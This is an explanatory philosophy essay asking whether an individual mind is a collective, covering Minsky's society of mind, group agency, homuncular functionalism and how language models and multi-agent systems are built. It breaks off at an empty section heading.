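# Is an individual mind a collective? Society-of-mind theories and the difference between one agent and many

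## What it means to call one mind a collective

Society-of-mind theories explain a single mind as the joint work of many simpler parts. The name comes from *The Society of Mind*, a 1986 book by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, but Freud had already described a mind whose parts pursue incompatible purposes. In recent decades, many cognitive scientists have come to attribute much of intelligent behaviour to scattered collections of processes. Over the same period, some philosophers and social scientists have argued that certain groups of people, such as courts and companies, have beliefs and goals of their own. In *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, Rupert (2019) thinks this timing is not a coincidence, because if a person's own thinking has no single centre, the lack of one is a poor reason to deny that a court has thoughts.

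Minsky tells a story about himself in *From Pain to Suffering*, a later draft chapter, that makes a convenient test case. He was trying to work on a technical theory and began to fall asleep. He then imagined that a rival, "Professor Challenger", was about to develop the same technique. This made him briefly angry and frustrated, his sleepiness receded, and he went on working. Challenger was not in fact developing the technique. He was a close friend who worked in a different field, but he and Minsky had recently argued, which made him easy to be angry at.

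Minsky explains the episode as an interaction between parts of the mind. A resource called Work was serving the goal of finishing, and another, called Sleep, was taking over. Work cannot switch Sleep off directly, but Anger inhibits Sleep and a certain fantasy arouses Anger, so Work can suppress Sleep by triggering the fantasy. Minsky argues that a direct connection did not evolve because animals that could simply switch off tiredness or hunger would wear themselves out or starve, and few would leave descendants.

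One can make three claims about that evening. The weakest is that Minsky's mind had parts. A stronger one is that it is useful to describe some of those parts, such as Work, as agents. The strongest is that Minsky himself was a group agent, as a committee can be. Neither of the first two claims implies the one after it, though it is easy to slide from each to the next.

Minsky's story of Work, Sleep and Anger is fairly good evidence that a mind has parts. If a single will ran everything, a tired person could just decide to be awake. Minsky admits that he is making up a theory to fit the episode, so the story is weak evidence for those three parts in particular, but something in him was resisting something else. Having parts is not enough to make a mind a collective, though, since a bicycle has parts and none of them wants anything.

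Minsky did not treat the parts of a mind as agents in any demanding sense either. In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind* he calls them "agents" but also describes each as "mindless by itself". Singh (2003) explains in *Examining the Society of Mind* that a typical agent is on the scale of a subroutine or a data structure in a computer program. Singh also warns against picturing a human community, since people are general-purpose and Minsky's agents each do something quite specialised.

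### What counts as an agent

Philosophers usually mean more by "agent". List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, which builds on his earlier work with Philip Pettit, sets three conditions. An agent has representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. It can also interact with its surroundings on the basis of both, pursuing its goals in line with its beliefs. List's example is someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen to get some. The conditions don't require a sense of right and wrong, and List thinks animals, robots and organised groups can meet them.

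In Minsky's telling, the part of the mind he calls Work seems to be an agent. It has a goal, and it has learned that Anger undermines Sleep and that a certain fantasy arouses Anger, so it uses the fantasy to hold off Sleep. Minsky compares this to using a stick to extend one's reach. But a storyteller can make almost anything sound like an agent by giving it a name and a purpose.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts an entity as an agent if treating it as one lets us predict its behaviour "usefully and voluminously". A human being passes this test, but a volcano fails because physics predicts its behaviour better. List accepts passing the test as good evidence of agency, but holds that what makes something an agent is really having the states we attribute to it. So if it is useful to describe a part of a mind as an agent, that nearly settles for Dennett that the part is one, while List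 would still ask whether it really has those states.

Minsky's Work is a weak candidate for an agent on either view. Calling it an agent lets us predict perhaps only that a sleepy person with a deadline will find some way to stay awake, and we could predict the same from a description of drives that inhibit one another. The case would be stronger if Work switched to other means when the fantasy failed. Minsky does list other means, including a measured dose of a stimulant, a pinch and an uncomfortable posture, and he holds that such tactics often come from small parts of the mind, though we usually credit them to "you". But we cannot tell from the story whether one part of the mind or the whole person chooses among them.

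The parts might also be stretches of a life rather than processes. Dietz (2018), in *Are My Temporal Parts Agents?*, asks whether a stretch such as "me-in-my-twenties" could be an agent with its own reasons for action.

Rupert objects that the definition is too schematic. It relies on our familiarity with everyday talk of beliefs and desires, and it doesn't show that "belief" refers to the same kind of state in a person and in a court. The word might cover two different kinds of state, as "jade" covers two different minerals. A notion of belief has to be detailed enough to help explain the human mind scientifically, yet loose enough that a company could have beliefs, and Rupert doubts that anyone has produced one. I would expect a definition meant to cover both robots and nation states to be schematic, so the three conditions are still usable for sorting cases. But the objection does limit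 what the sorting proves, for parts of a mind as well as for groups. A part of a mind could have something that deserves the name "goal" without having anything much like a person's goal.

### When a collection is itself an agent

A group agent is a collection of agents that, as a single system, meets List's conditions. An aggregate is a collection whose members act side by side without forming a further agent. Roelofs's *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups* takes an example of an aggregate from John Searle, in which everyone in a park runs under the gazebo because each believes it is going to rain and wants to stay dry. Every runner is an agent, but the crowd is not, because once we have explained each person's run, there is nothing left for a group agent to explain.

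On List's account, cooperation alone does not make a group an agent. When workers strike or villagers build something for common use, the agency still lies with the individuals. Roelofs examines what even this intermediate case, joint action, requires. Suppose five soldiers all want to capture a bunker, and each has learned separately of a weak spot that several attackers together could exploit. Their communications have broken down, so none of them knows that the others know, and nobody attacks even though they all have the right beliefs and desires. Roelofs adds that, besides being able to communicate, members must be able to settle on one plan and be willing to bear their share of the burden.

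A court can impose a sentence that most of its judges would reject. Suppose three judges must decide whether the defendant committed an act and whether such acts deserve harsh punishment. Judge A answers yes to both. Judge B thinks the defendant did it but favours leniency. Judge C favours harsh punishment for such acts but thinks the defendant innocent. If the judges vote on each question separately, each gets two yes votes and the court punishes harshly, although only A holds both of the views that justify the sentence. If they vote directly on the sentence, harsh punishment loses two to one. Explaining the ruling therefore requires describing the court's voting procedure as well as its judges' opinions.

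List argues for taking such agents literally on explanatory grounds. Economists model firms as rational agents, and scholars of international relations model states the same way, and they cannot make sense of the behaviour otherwise. If a science must ascribe a property to something, we have a provisional reason to think that the thing has it. The members of a group can disagree, so long as the ascription still explains what the group does. Spiegel (2026) rejects group agency and sees synchronised individuals where List sees a further agent.

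Solving a problem together is weaker evidence of group agency than it looks. Peck and Chemero (2024), in *Questioning Two Common Assumptions concerning Group Agency and Group Cognition*, retell the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's account of navigation on US naval ships. Two sailors on deck take the bearings of landmarks and telephone the numbers to a third, who writes them down with the time, and a fourth draws the lines on a chart. Three such lines form a small triangle that contains the ship. None of the four needs to know how to do the whole task. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig objects to arguments of this sort that a group can solve a problem without any group-level thinker wanting it solved, because each member just intentionally contributes. Peck and Chemero answer that the sailors often don't know what the overall problem is, so they can hardly be intending to solve it. This damages Ludwig's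 account of what the members are doing, but it doesn't show that the group itself has a desire, which List's conditions require for the chart team to be an agent and not just a working part of the ship's company.

Minsky was plainly an agent that evening, but he was a group agent only if his parts were agents too. If Work and Sleep are as mindless as the *Prologue* describes, then a person is an agent built from non-agents, as a robot is, and is unlike a committee, whose members are agents. If Work and Sleep are agents, we still need evidence that together they form another agent. A single outcome isn't enough. Two teams in a tug-of-war produce a single result, but nobody thinks that the two teams together wanted the rope to go that way. A body ending up at the desk or in bed is no better evidence. Stronger evidence is that Minsky had beliefs and plans, about his theory, his friend and the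 next day, that explain his conduct far beyond the contest between staying awake and dozing off.

### How a language model works

The same questions arise for AI systems, with the advantage that engineers can inspect the parts and rewire them. Most of these systems contain language models. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. After "So long and thanks for", its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write, the program draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Once "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. Language models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text so far, including what the model has written, is called the context.

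The model is a large neural network, a long calculation that uses numbers called parameters, which are set by training. The calculation runs through many layers, one after another. At each layer, the network represents each token as a list of numbers called the hidden state. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) describes how the network multiplies the hidden state by matrices of parameters to compute two shorter lists, a key and a value.

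Keys and values are how one token affects another. For the newest token, at position t, the network also computes a query, and comparing the query with the key of every token so far yields a set of weights α. The result is a weighted sum of the values v:

oₜ = αₜ₁v₁ + αₜ₂v₂ + … + αₜₜvₜ

Only the newest token's query appears in this sum, but the keys and values of all the tokens do. Since the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, the program can store them in a KV cache, which takes memory but avoids recomputing them, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains. The cache fills in one pass over the prompt and then grows by one key and one value per token in each part of the network that uses them. A second model that receives only the text has to compute its own hidden states from the start.

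Engineers combine such networks in several ways. A mixture-of-experts model is one network in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. An ensemble uses a rule to combine the separate outputs of several models, or of several runs of one model. A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents, each with its own context, that read one another's messages. List remarks that research on multi-agent systems typically concerns the interplay between the agents and less often addresses whether the whole system is an agent too.

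List thinks nothing in principle separates these cases from the human ones. On his view, agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware", so a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware is people. Peck and Chemero doubt that individuals were ever the standard case. They point to the microbes in the human gut, which may be as much a part of a person as something living inside one, and to the biologist Michael Levin, who holds that all intelligence is collective. *Why do individuals matter?*, an essay on personhood, allows that several human beings may make up one "group person" and that one human being may be the site of several persons. If persons and groups are both organised sets of parts, what still distinguishes them?

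## Explaining a mind by simpler agents inside it

One difference between a mind and a group might be how clever their parts are. A court consists of people who can each think through a case alone, and we can explain the court's reasoning by theirs. Explaining a person's thinking in the same way goes wrong, and philosophers call this the homunculus problem. A homunculus (Latin for "little man") is a part of a mind described as if it were a small agent with a task.

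Suppose someone explains seeing by saying that the eye forms an image, the nerves carry it into the brain, and something there looks at it. That something must be able to see, which is the ability we wanted to explain. If it sees the way we do, it needs an inner viewer of its own, and so does that viewer. Balderas Rosas (2014) reports in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* that Descartes warned against imagining a second pair of eyes in the brain but also suggested that the soul could look at the pictures there. Nizami (2017) argues in *Reductionism ad absurdum* that the viewer would need eyes to watch the nerve cells firing, something like legs to get around, and a memory, and therefore a brain, which must contain another viewer. An endless series of viewers might need endless time or energy to see one thing.

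Stopping the series at the third viewer doesn't help, because its seeing is as mysterious as ours was at the start, so the explanation was already empty with one viewer. Theorists can make the same mistake without drawing a little man. Nizami quotes the AI researcher Allen Newell's complaint that many psychological models leave the hard work to an unexplained intelligent agent called the "executive".

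### Splitting up the little man

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that imagining a little man in the head could help explain the mind for a while. Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, tells a deliberately silly story in which the little man keeps a library. When we want to tie our shoes, he fetches a volume called *Tying One's Shoes* and presses a labelled button for each instruction. One button sets off wheels and levers that make the left hand take hold of the lace. Fodor points out that this explains something, because the book lists the steps. The little man only stands in for abilities that psychology cannot yet explain.

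We can then start to replace the little man. In Fodor's next version, he rings a shop foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces. The foreman supervises workers who don't know how to tie a shoe. Some search the incoming signals for traces of shoelace, and others flex the fingers of the left hand.

The psychologist Fred Attneave had made the general point in 1961. In a passage that Nizami quotes, he says that the regress begins only if we make the homunculus do everything. He allows homunculi nested one inside another, as long as each step inwards removes at least one function. If the outermost has twenty functions, there can be at most twenty homunculi.

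Dennett gave the idea its best-known form in his 1978 book *Brainstorms*, and *Competition in the brain* (Dennett, 2008) reprints the passage. An AI programmer begins with a task described in mental terms, such as understanding questions in English. The programmer divides it among subsystems that evaluate, remember or oversee, then divides each of those among less clever ones. The process ends when the parts are so simple that a machine can replace them, because they need only enough intelligence to "pick the larger of two numbers when directed to".

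William Lycan named this approach homuncular functionalism. He describes a team whose members are "individually more specialized and less talented" than the person they explain. Figdor's *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy* requires the parts' capacities to be different from, and simpler than, the capacity they explain. The parts must also be divided further until nothing mental is left, a step Dennett calls discharging the homunculi.

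### A chess move, down to the switches

An old-fashioned program can choose a decent chess move, and we can trace how that capacity splits into simpler ones, down to the simplest.

At the top level, one homunculus lists the legal moves, another scores positions, and a third, the overseer, runs the procedure without knowing how a bishop moves or what a queen is worth. For each move White could make, the overseer goes through Black's replies and notes the lowest score any of them leaves. It then chooses the move whose lowest score is highest.

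The scorer splits into a table of piece values and some arithmetic. A pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and the score is White's total minus Black's. Suppose the totals are equal and White is considering three moves. White's queen can take a guarded knight, for a score of +3 if Black overlooks the queen. The overseer assumes that Black will take the queen in return, which makes the score −6. White's bishop can take an unguarded pawn, for +1. White's rook can retreat, but Black can then take a pawn, for −1.

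To choose among −6, +1 and −1, the overseer needs only a clerk who keeps the best number so far and compares it with the next. This is the clerk Dennett had in mind, and a circuit can replace it. Adding 10 to each score removes the minus signs and gives 4, 11 and 9, which are 0100, 1011 and 1001 in binary. To compare 11 with 9, the circuit reads the digits from left to right until they differ. In the third place, 11 has a 1 and 9 has a 0, so 11 is larger, and White takes the pawn. A handful of switches can do this. Simple operations can also replace the homunculus that lists the moves. For a knight, they add to and subtract from the knight's row and column to find its eight possible moves, then check that each square is on the board and doesn't hold a friendly piece.

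No one would say that a single switch in a chess computer is trying to win. The example therefore shows that a system can choose sensible chess moves even though none of its parts can. It is much weaker evidence about people. The chess program divides neatly into simpler parts because a programmer designed it from the top down, and no one has finished a similar breakdown of how people understand a sentence or recognise a friend's face.

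Nizami objects that Attneave and Dennett merely assume the regress away. This is fair if it means that they never prove that every mental capacity will split into simpler ones, because homuncular functionalism is a bet on future explanations. Nizami also points out that neurons can't sit inside other neurons as nested homunculi sit inside one another. On this reading, Attneave and Dennett describe something more like an army's chain of command, in which platoons are inside companies only on paper. But the chess program is organised this way and works. Its adder is one of the parts that make up the scorer, rather than a separate thing hidden inside it.

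### Can a part of a brain believe anything?

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think that the scheme goes wrong at its first step, when it gives a mental task to a part of someone. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they hold that words such as "believes", "sees" and "decides" make literal sense only for a whole animal. They call the error the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. It is like saying that an aeroplane's engines fly, or that the cone-shaped pulley inside a clock keeps time. Flying and timekeeping are entirely mechanical, so the objection doesn't depend on any mystery about minds.

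Bennett and Hacker argue that nothing could count as a part of the brain believing something, even in a rudimentary way, because we tell what people believe from how they behave. If a little girl sees the cat run under the sofa and toddles over to look for it, we can say that she thinks the cat is there. A part of her brain can't toddle over to the sofa, look under it or be puzzled to find no cat.

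Dennett agrees that no part of a brain has a fully fledged belief, but thinks belief comes in weaker forms. A young child can "sort of" believe that her father is a doctor with only a limited idea of what a doctor is. He suggests that when someone walks towards an open door, one part of the brain might likewise "sort of" believe that the door is there. Bennett and Hacker reply that the child meets some of the ordinary standards for belief, because she says that Daddy is a doctor and can point to his office, whereas the brain part meets none. They add that saying the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, "sort of remembers" for a short while explains nothing about how anyone remembers.

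That last complaint is right about any explanation that stops there. "The scorer judges the position" would be just as empty if nobody could say how. It becomes informative once we replace the scorer with a list of values and an adder, and then we can drop the word "judges". Balderas Rosas, drawing on Bennett and Hacker's own book, lists several ways to avoid their charge, including using the mental word in an extended or metaphorical sense, and Dennett's scheme can survive if it uses such words that way.

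If "Work wants to finish the theory" is a placeholder for a mechanism, it can't support the claim that a person contains agents. List's conditions require that an agent really have beliefs and goals, and the placeholder doesn't yet show that any part of Minsky has them.

### Must the parts be less clever?

Figdor criticizes the scheme from the opposite side, arguing that a part may have the same capacity as the whole. Explanations outside psychology often work this way, and nobody considers them fallacious. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate, and a machine that lifts boxes may do so with an engine whose camshaft lifts valve covers. Figdor thinks an explanation should not leave the capacity itself mysterious. To avoid this, we need a precise account of what the capacity is, which we can then test on anything, whatever its size.

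The chief example is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 for choices between two options. Someone looks at a blurry picture and presses a key to report whether it shows a house or a face. In a simple form of the model, evidence x builds up step by step:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + v + noise

Here v is the average push that the picture gives towards the right answer, and it is larger when the picture is clearer. The person answers "house" when x reaches an upper limit and "face" when it reaches a lower one. If the experimenter asks for speed, the limits move closer together, so answers come sooner, but the noise more often carries x to the wrong limit. Researchers have used the same model to study decisions in fruit flies with a genetic flaw that also affects humans. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed another model, of learning by prediction, from data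 on animals, but they suggested that it might also apply to groups of neurons.

Figdor seems right that explaining a remembering brain by its remembering parts isn't circular, as long as someone can eventually explain how the parts remember. The chain of parts must end because a brain is finite. But the equation captures only some of what we ordinarily mean by deciding. Evidence could build up to a limit in a cluster of cells that has no goals, and an agent needs goals. Figdor grants that a word such as "decide" doesn't automatically keep its meaning when a model moves to a new domain. A good fit would show that a part of a brain can do something the person does, but would leave open whether that part is an agent.

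### Neurons that look after themselves

Dennett himself came to distrust the picture of the mind as an orderly hierarchy of clerks and overseers. *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia* (Dennett 1989) compares it to a university in which authority runs from provost to dean to teaching assistant and every post is created for a purpose. He thinks evolution is more like a party host who gives jobs to whoever turns up. Artificial neural networks gave him an example. One unit may be active whenever the subject is dogs, so it looks like the clerk for dogs. But the network recognises dogs almost as well when that unit is disabled, and fails when we instead disable the units that seemed to mean nothing. The strongest chess programs now score positions with neural networks. These networks still work by arithmetic, but they needn't contain a part that counts the pieces or a list of what each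 piece is worth.

By 2008 Dennett had gone further. He regretted calling the homunculi a "committee", which suggests clear lines of reporting, and comparing neurons to machines without noting how unlike computer parts they are. Every circuit in a computer gets electricity however little it contributes, but he thought neurons must compete for energy and raw materials, and that those that gain influence in their networks win. In an interview reposted online as *dennett on the selfish neuron etc*, he cites experiments by Alvaro Pascual-Leone in which blindfolded people's visual cortex began adapting to touch. He takes this as a reason to think of neurons as "micro-agents" and ask what they gain from the new work.

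The takeover isn't strong evidence that neurons want anything, because a rule that strengthens busy connections and weakens idle ones might produce it without any wants. Dennett doesn't mean wanting in any rich sense, since he remarks that if individual neurons are conscious, so is athlete's foot. His scheme still has clerks, but he now looks for them inside the neuron, among proteins that do one thing over and over.

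Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, think the change creates more problems for Dennett than he admits. In the old scheme, psychologists split a capacity such as memory into storing and retrieving, split those again, and expected to reach neurons eventually. If neurons have concerns of their own, a description built up from them may never match the one psychologists reach by splitting capacities. A network might predict a property that appears in no breakdown of remembering. A researcher who saw that network become active during a memory test and labelled it "the encoder" would be wrong about what it does.

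Gessell and De Brigard describe this as a possibility and don't name a real network that works this way. Much of their evidence shows that neurons are complicated. Neurons pass signals through direct physical links as well as synapses, release chemicals that affect whole circuits, and may carry signals about several stimuli at once. Something that complicated can still lack goals. But the worry doesn't depend on neurons being agents, since the dog unit's apparent role was misleading even though it had no wants.

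### Parts of a mind and members of a committee

If neurons are agents, then a person meets the definition of a group agent, with billions of members, none of which has an opinion about chess. But this group would be unlike an ordinary committee. Homuncular functionalism explains a clever whole by dividing it into parts that are less clever at each step, while the members of a committee may be as able as the committee or more so.

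The court with three judges breaks Lycan's rule, because any of the judges could decide the whole case alone and so is no less talented than the court. The explanation still works because we wanted to know how three opinions become one decision, not how anything manages to think about guilt, and a machine that counts votes could do that step. The simple part of the court is the rule that combines the judges' opinions, whereas the simple parts of the chess program are at the bottom, and cleverness appears only when enough of them work together.

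Hutchins's navigation team is a harder case. Taking a bearing and telephoning it through is much simpler than navigating a ship, so the sailors' jobs fit the homuncular scheme rather well, but the sailors themselves don't. The one on the telephone could learn to plot the chart, or decide that the captain is steering badly and say so. A full description of the telephone job therefore leaves out nearly everything about the sailor, whereas a description of the adding covers everything the adder can do.

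On this measure a neuron falls between the adder and the sailor. It has to keep itself alive whatever the network is doing, but it could never take over from the person as a judge could take over from the court. A mind whose parts were full minds, if one is possible, would fall toward the judges' end of the scale. Minsky meant the agents in his theory, which he groups into larger "agencies", to be close to the adder. But Work, which in his story uses a fantasy to stir up Anger, seems capable of more than an adder is.

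## Minsky's society of mind

Minsky's theory grew out of a robot that he and the mathematician Seymour Papert set out to make at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1960s. They wanted it to build with children's blocks, using a television camera and a mechanical hand. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky recalls that they and their students spent several years on it and wrote hundreds of small programs. When the programs that looked for blocks did badly, the team added others that checked by touch. The laboratory's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972* describes the progress. At first the machine could barely see a single well-lit cube clearly enough to add it to a tower. A few years later it could take apart a pile of blocks that partly hid one another and rebuild it in mirror image.

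Much of the difficulty came from things adults never think about. For example, the robot needed a way to avoid taking its next block from the tower it was building. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

### Building a tower

Minsky asks us to imagine a child stacking blocks. A part of the child's mind called Builder switches on three other parts. Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts on another block, and End decides whether the tower is high enough. Add switches on Find, Get and Put. Find uses See to recognise a free block, Get uses Move and Grasp to pick it up, and Put uses Move and Release to set it on top. The chain continues down to the parts that work the muscles.

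None of these parts can build a tower by itself. Builder only turns on Begin, Add and End in a fixed way, so it never touches a block and can't plan or cope with an accident. Put can place a block but contains no information about towers. The skill depends on how the parts connect. Minsky prints their names twice, once as a bare list and once with lines showing which part works for which, and notes that nobody could predict from the list what Builder does. Similarly, six boards nailed into a box can hold a mouse because each blocks one direction, though no single board could hold it.

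The book's *Glossary and Bibliography* defines an "agent" as any part of the mind simple enough to understand by itself, and an "agency" as an assembly of parts considered in terms of what it can do as a unit. Builder is an agent when seen from inside, as a few switches for other parts, and an agency to anyone watching the tower go up, because it seems to know how to build. A car's steering wheel is likewise an agency to the driver, who doesn't care how it works, and an agent to a mechanic tracing the shaft and gears.

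So far the parts form a hierarchy, in which each part is controlled by one above it, but this arrangement soon breaks down. To find out whether a pile has two blocks or three, the child's See may need Move to push the front block aside, and Move needs See to check that nothing is in the arm's way. Each uses the other, so neither can be at the top. Minsky calls this a heterarchy. It works only if a part can remember what it was doing when another job interrupted it, which is one reason so much of the theory concerns memory.

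### Memory without a storeroom

In *K-Lines*, a section of the book, Minsky proposes that a memory is a "knowledge-line", or K-line, a wire-like structure that attaches itself to whichever parts of the mind are active when we solve a problem or have a good idea. Turning on the K-line later reactivates those parts and puts us into a similar state of mind. He rejects the idea that we keep memories in the mind as we keep things in a cupboard. Minsky credits Kenneth Haase, a student at the laboratory, with comparing K-lines to marking tools while repairing a bicycle. If you smear your hands with red paint before you start, every tool you use will have red marks on it, and next time you can begin by taking out all the red tools.

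Any wrench you try gets painted, even if it doesn't fit, so Minsky admits that K-lines need cleverer policies than marking everything used. They must also avoid bringing back too much. *Level-Bands* proposes that a K-line attaches firmly at one level of detail and only weakly above and below it. A K-line for kites might therefore supply a likely colour, which we would replace as soon as we saw a kite of a different colour.

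Minsky calls a K-line that reaches several agencies at once a polyneme. The polyneme for "apple" sets the colour agency to red, the shape agency to round and the size agency to about the size of an apple. *Polynemes* explains that each agency receives the same signal but has learned its own response. An object's properties can also activate its polyneme. In the example in *Closing the Ring*, any three of an apple's five properties are enough to do this, and the polyneme then brings back the rest.

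For more complicated things, Minsky uses frames, an idea from his earlier paper *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*. A frame is a remembered outline of a familiar kind of situation, such as a child's birthday party. It has slots for the details, which start out filled with assumptions that we drop when we learn better. We might expect a cake until we see that there isn't one.

Minsky's parts rarely send one another messages. He thought they were too simple to share a language, because a part that does very little has few states that correspond to anything in another part. *A K-Line-Based Language for Artificial Intelligence Programming* (Hearn, 2002) gives an example of how parts can work together without one. To pick up an apple, a part first puts the visual agency into the state it has when it sees an apple, then switches on grasping. It doesn't need to send the grasping part a message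 about what to grasp, because the visual agency is now disposed to notice apples. One person can influence what another looks for by talking, but can't directly set the state of the other's visual system.

### When the parts disagree

Many children like knocking towers down as much as building them, so Minsky adds a part called Wrecker. Wrecker may be ready to smash the tower while Builder is still trying to make it taller. Both work for Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. All three work for Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep.

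Under Minsky's principle of noncompromise, the longer a conflict lasts among a part's subordinates, the weaker that part becomes against its own rivals. If Builder and Wrecker keep conflicting, Play-with-Blocks may lose control to Play-with-Dolls. If the conflict still isn't settled, Play itself weakens, and the child goes off to eat or sleep. Wrecker, no longer controlled by Play, may still knock down the tower with one last kick as the child leaves.

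A judge who loses in the three-judge court has still had a say in the ruling, but under noncompromise both sides of a quarrel lose control and a part outside it takes over. Minsky has a good reason for this, since small parts don't know enough to bargain. He allows that larger agencies might, as when Wrecker waits for one more block in return for a louder crash. His evidence for the principle is mostly everyday experience, such as how easily we get distracted once our work starts going badly. This suggests that trouble makes it harder to stay on a task, but it doesn't show that the trouble is a dispute between parts.

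Papert applied the same idea to child development. The psychologist Jean Piaget had found that when someone pours water from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one, younger children think there is now more water, while older children know the amount is the same. Minsky (1988), in *Papert's Principle*, explains the change with three parts of the mind. Tall answers "more", Thin answers "less", and Confined answers "the same", because nobody has added or spilled any water. In younger children, Tall's answer wins. Older children have gained two managers, Appearance and History. Appearance groups Tall with Thin and gives no answer when they conflict, and History then decides by consulting Confined.

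Papert's principle is that some of the most crucial steps in mental growth come from new ways of managing skills we already have. This works only if the manager groups the right skills. If it grouped Tall with Confined instead of Thin, those two would cancel out, leaving Thin to answer that there is less water. Minsky suggests that minds group parts with similar skills, but he doesn't explain how a child's mind finds out which skills are similar.

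### What the self is for

In this design no part is in overall charge. Minsky uses the capitalized "Self" for the inner someone who supposedly does our wanting and deciding, and he calls it a myth. A Self that could do all that would leave the rest of the mind with nothing to do, and explaining the Self would restart the homunculus regress.

He nevertheless thinks the idea of a self is useful. We each have beliefs about what we are like and ideals about what we ought to be, and these stop us from changing too quickly. Someone who dropped every plan at the next impulse would never get much done. A child acquires many of these ideals through the praise and disapproval of people they are attached to. *The Society of Mind* (Muco, 2015), a set of teaching slides from MIT, lists reasons why we believe in a single self, including that we find it hard to think two different thoughts at once.

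A person can still be one agent, since List's conditions don't require a central controller. An ideal that keeps someone working on the same project for ten years is good evidence that the whole person has a goal, wherever in the brain the decisions happen.

When *The Society of Mind* came out, Kirkus Reviews complained that Minsky had more to say about how a mind does specific tasks than about how it stays coherent over a day or a lifetime, or about who makes the final decisions. Minsky answers the second complaint, since he thinks a mind doesn't need a centre of control at the top. The first complaint is fairer, because he explains where our long-term goals come from much better than how thousands of processes manage to stick to them.

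### Trying to build one

Few people have tried to build much of the theory. Singh says this is partly because Minsky scattered its mechanisms through the book. He contrasts the theory with Soar, which went through a series of working versions and was the AI researcher Allen Newell's attempt to explain intelligence with a small set of mechanisms.

The most direct attempt is an MIT master's thesis, *Building Grounded Abstractions for Artificial Intelligence Programming* (Hearn, 2001). It describes a network of about 350 units, most of which set their activity by adding up weighted inputs. The network steers a simulated creature around a flat world of walls, coloured blocks, boxes and moving food. The creature can take in the details of only one object at a time. To find food, the network loads "small, round, green" into a short-term memory called the target. The creature's eye then moves from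 place to place until what it sees matches the target, and the creature heads towards it. To put a red block in the red box, the network uses a frame with slots for what to fetch and where to take it, and the creature can find its way around walls.

The drives to sort blocks, avoid hunger and avoid pain inhibit one another, so only one controls the creature at a time. Hunger grows until it outweighs sorting. Pain takes over at once and fades slowly, so the creature doesn't walk straight back into the wall. This is simpler than noncompromise, because a stronger drive takes over even when the current activity is going well. Boredom is closer to noncompromise because it builds up while the creature isn't moving forward, as often happens when it looks for food where there is none, and eventually sends the creature to a distant place.

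Hearn's creature is good evidence that K-lines, polynemes and frames are more than metaphors, because simple units can implement them and produce sensible behaviour with no central decision-maker, though this is not evidence that human minds work this way. Hearn left out level-bands and learning, and encoded the creature's map of its world by hand.

Building the system exposed gaps in the theory. Minsky gives no detailed mechanism for temporary K-lines, the short-term memories that would let someone keep an apple in mind while looking at a glass of water. If the same visual parts have to hold both, one may disturb the other. Hearn solved this by giving each agency extra copies of itself, one for each role a memory might play. The copies also let the network compare a remembered object directly with a visible one, whereas Minsky had suspected that brains compare two ideas by switching quickly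 between them and noticing which parts change.

This makes the theory hard to test. If it is compatible with both copying and switching, finding either in a brain would not count against it. Minsky admits that nobody had simulated his theories, partly because he hadn't specified them clearly enough. Papert's account of the water glasses is one of the more testable parts. It implies that younger children already know that nobody added water, but that the look of the glass overrides what they know. An experimenter could hide the water levels behind a screen and ask again. If the children still gave the wrong answer, that would count against Papert's explanation.

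The lack of a general learning method now looks like the more serious weakness. Minsky describes several kinds of learning, such as remembering single cases and finding one description that fits many, but no procedure that would build Builder from experience. Hearn argued that researchers should first work out what structures a mind needs and only then design a way to learn them. Language models succeeded in the opposite order. Their designers chose a general network and training procedure, and the models acquired a wide range of skills without anyone specifying a Find or a Get. Minsky could still be right that a capable mind contains many different mechanisms, since training might produce them. Some researchers now claim that it has produced something like a society inside reasoning models.

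### How much of the "society" is left

Minsky's earlier description of the mind was more literal. Singh quotes an unpublished 1976 draft by Minsky and Papert that describes the mind as a "community" of "sub-persons" whose inner conversations really happen. By 1986 Minsky was reserving "community" for organisations of people, because he didn't want to suggest that a mind resembles a human community in any particular way. Hearn avoided the word "agent", partly because Minsky sometimes uses it for a single unit and sometimes for a whole collection.

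An agent as simple as a subroutine, such as Grasp, is not a member of a society in any ordinary sense, because it has no interests that the rest of the mind could respect or betray. Some of the larger agencies are better candidates. Minsky defines a goal as a description of a desired state, held by an agency whose actions tend to make the present more like that state. An agency that also keeps track of the current state comes close to meeting List's conditions. Hearn's creature does this in a simple way, comparing what it sees with a stored description of food and moving when the two match.

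Even these agencies are not separate individuals. Avoiding hunger and sorting blocks both rely on the same eye, the same target memory and the same routine for walking up to things, and neither could do anything without these shared parts. A court loses a whole mind when a judge resigns, but the creature would lose only a few connections if someone removed block-sorting. It is therefore unclear whether the creature contains two agents that share a body or one agent that uses the same equipment for two jobs.

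## When parts with different preferences act as one agent

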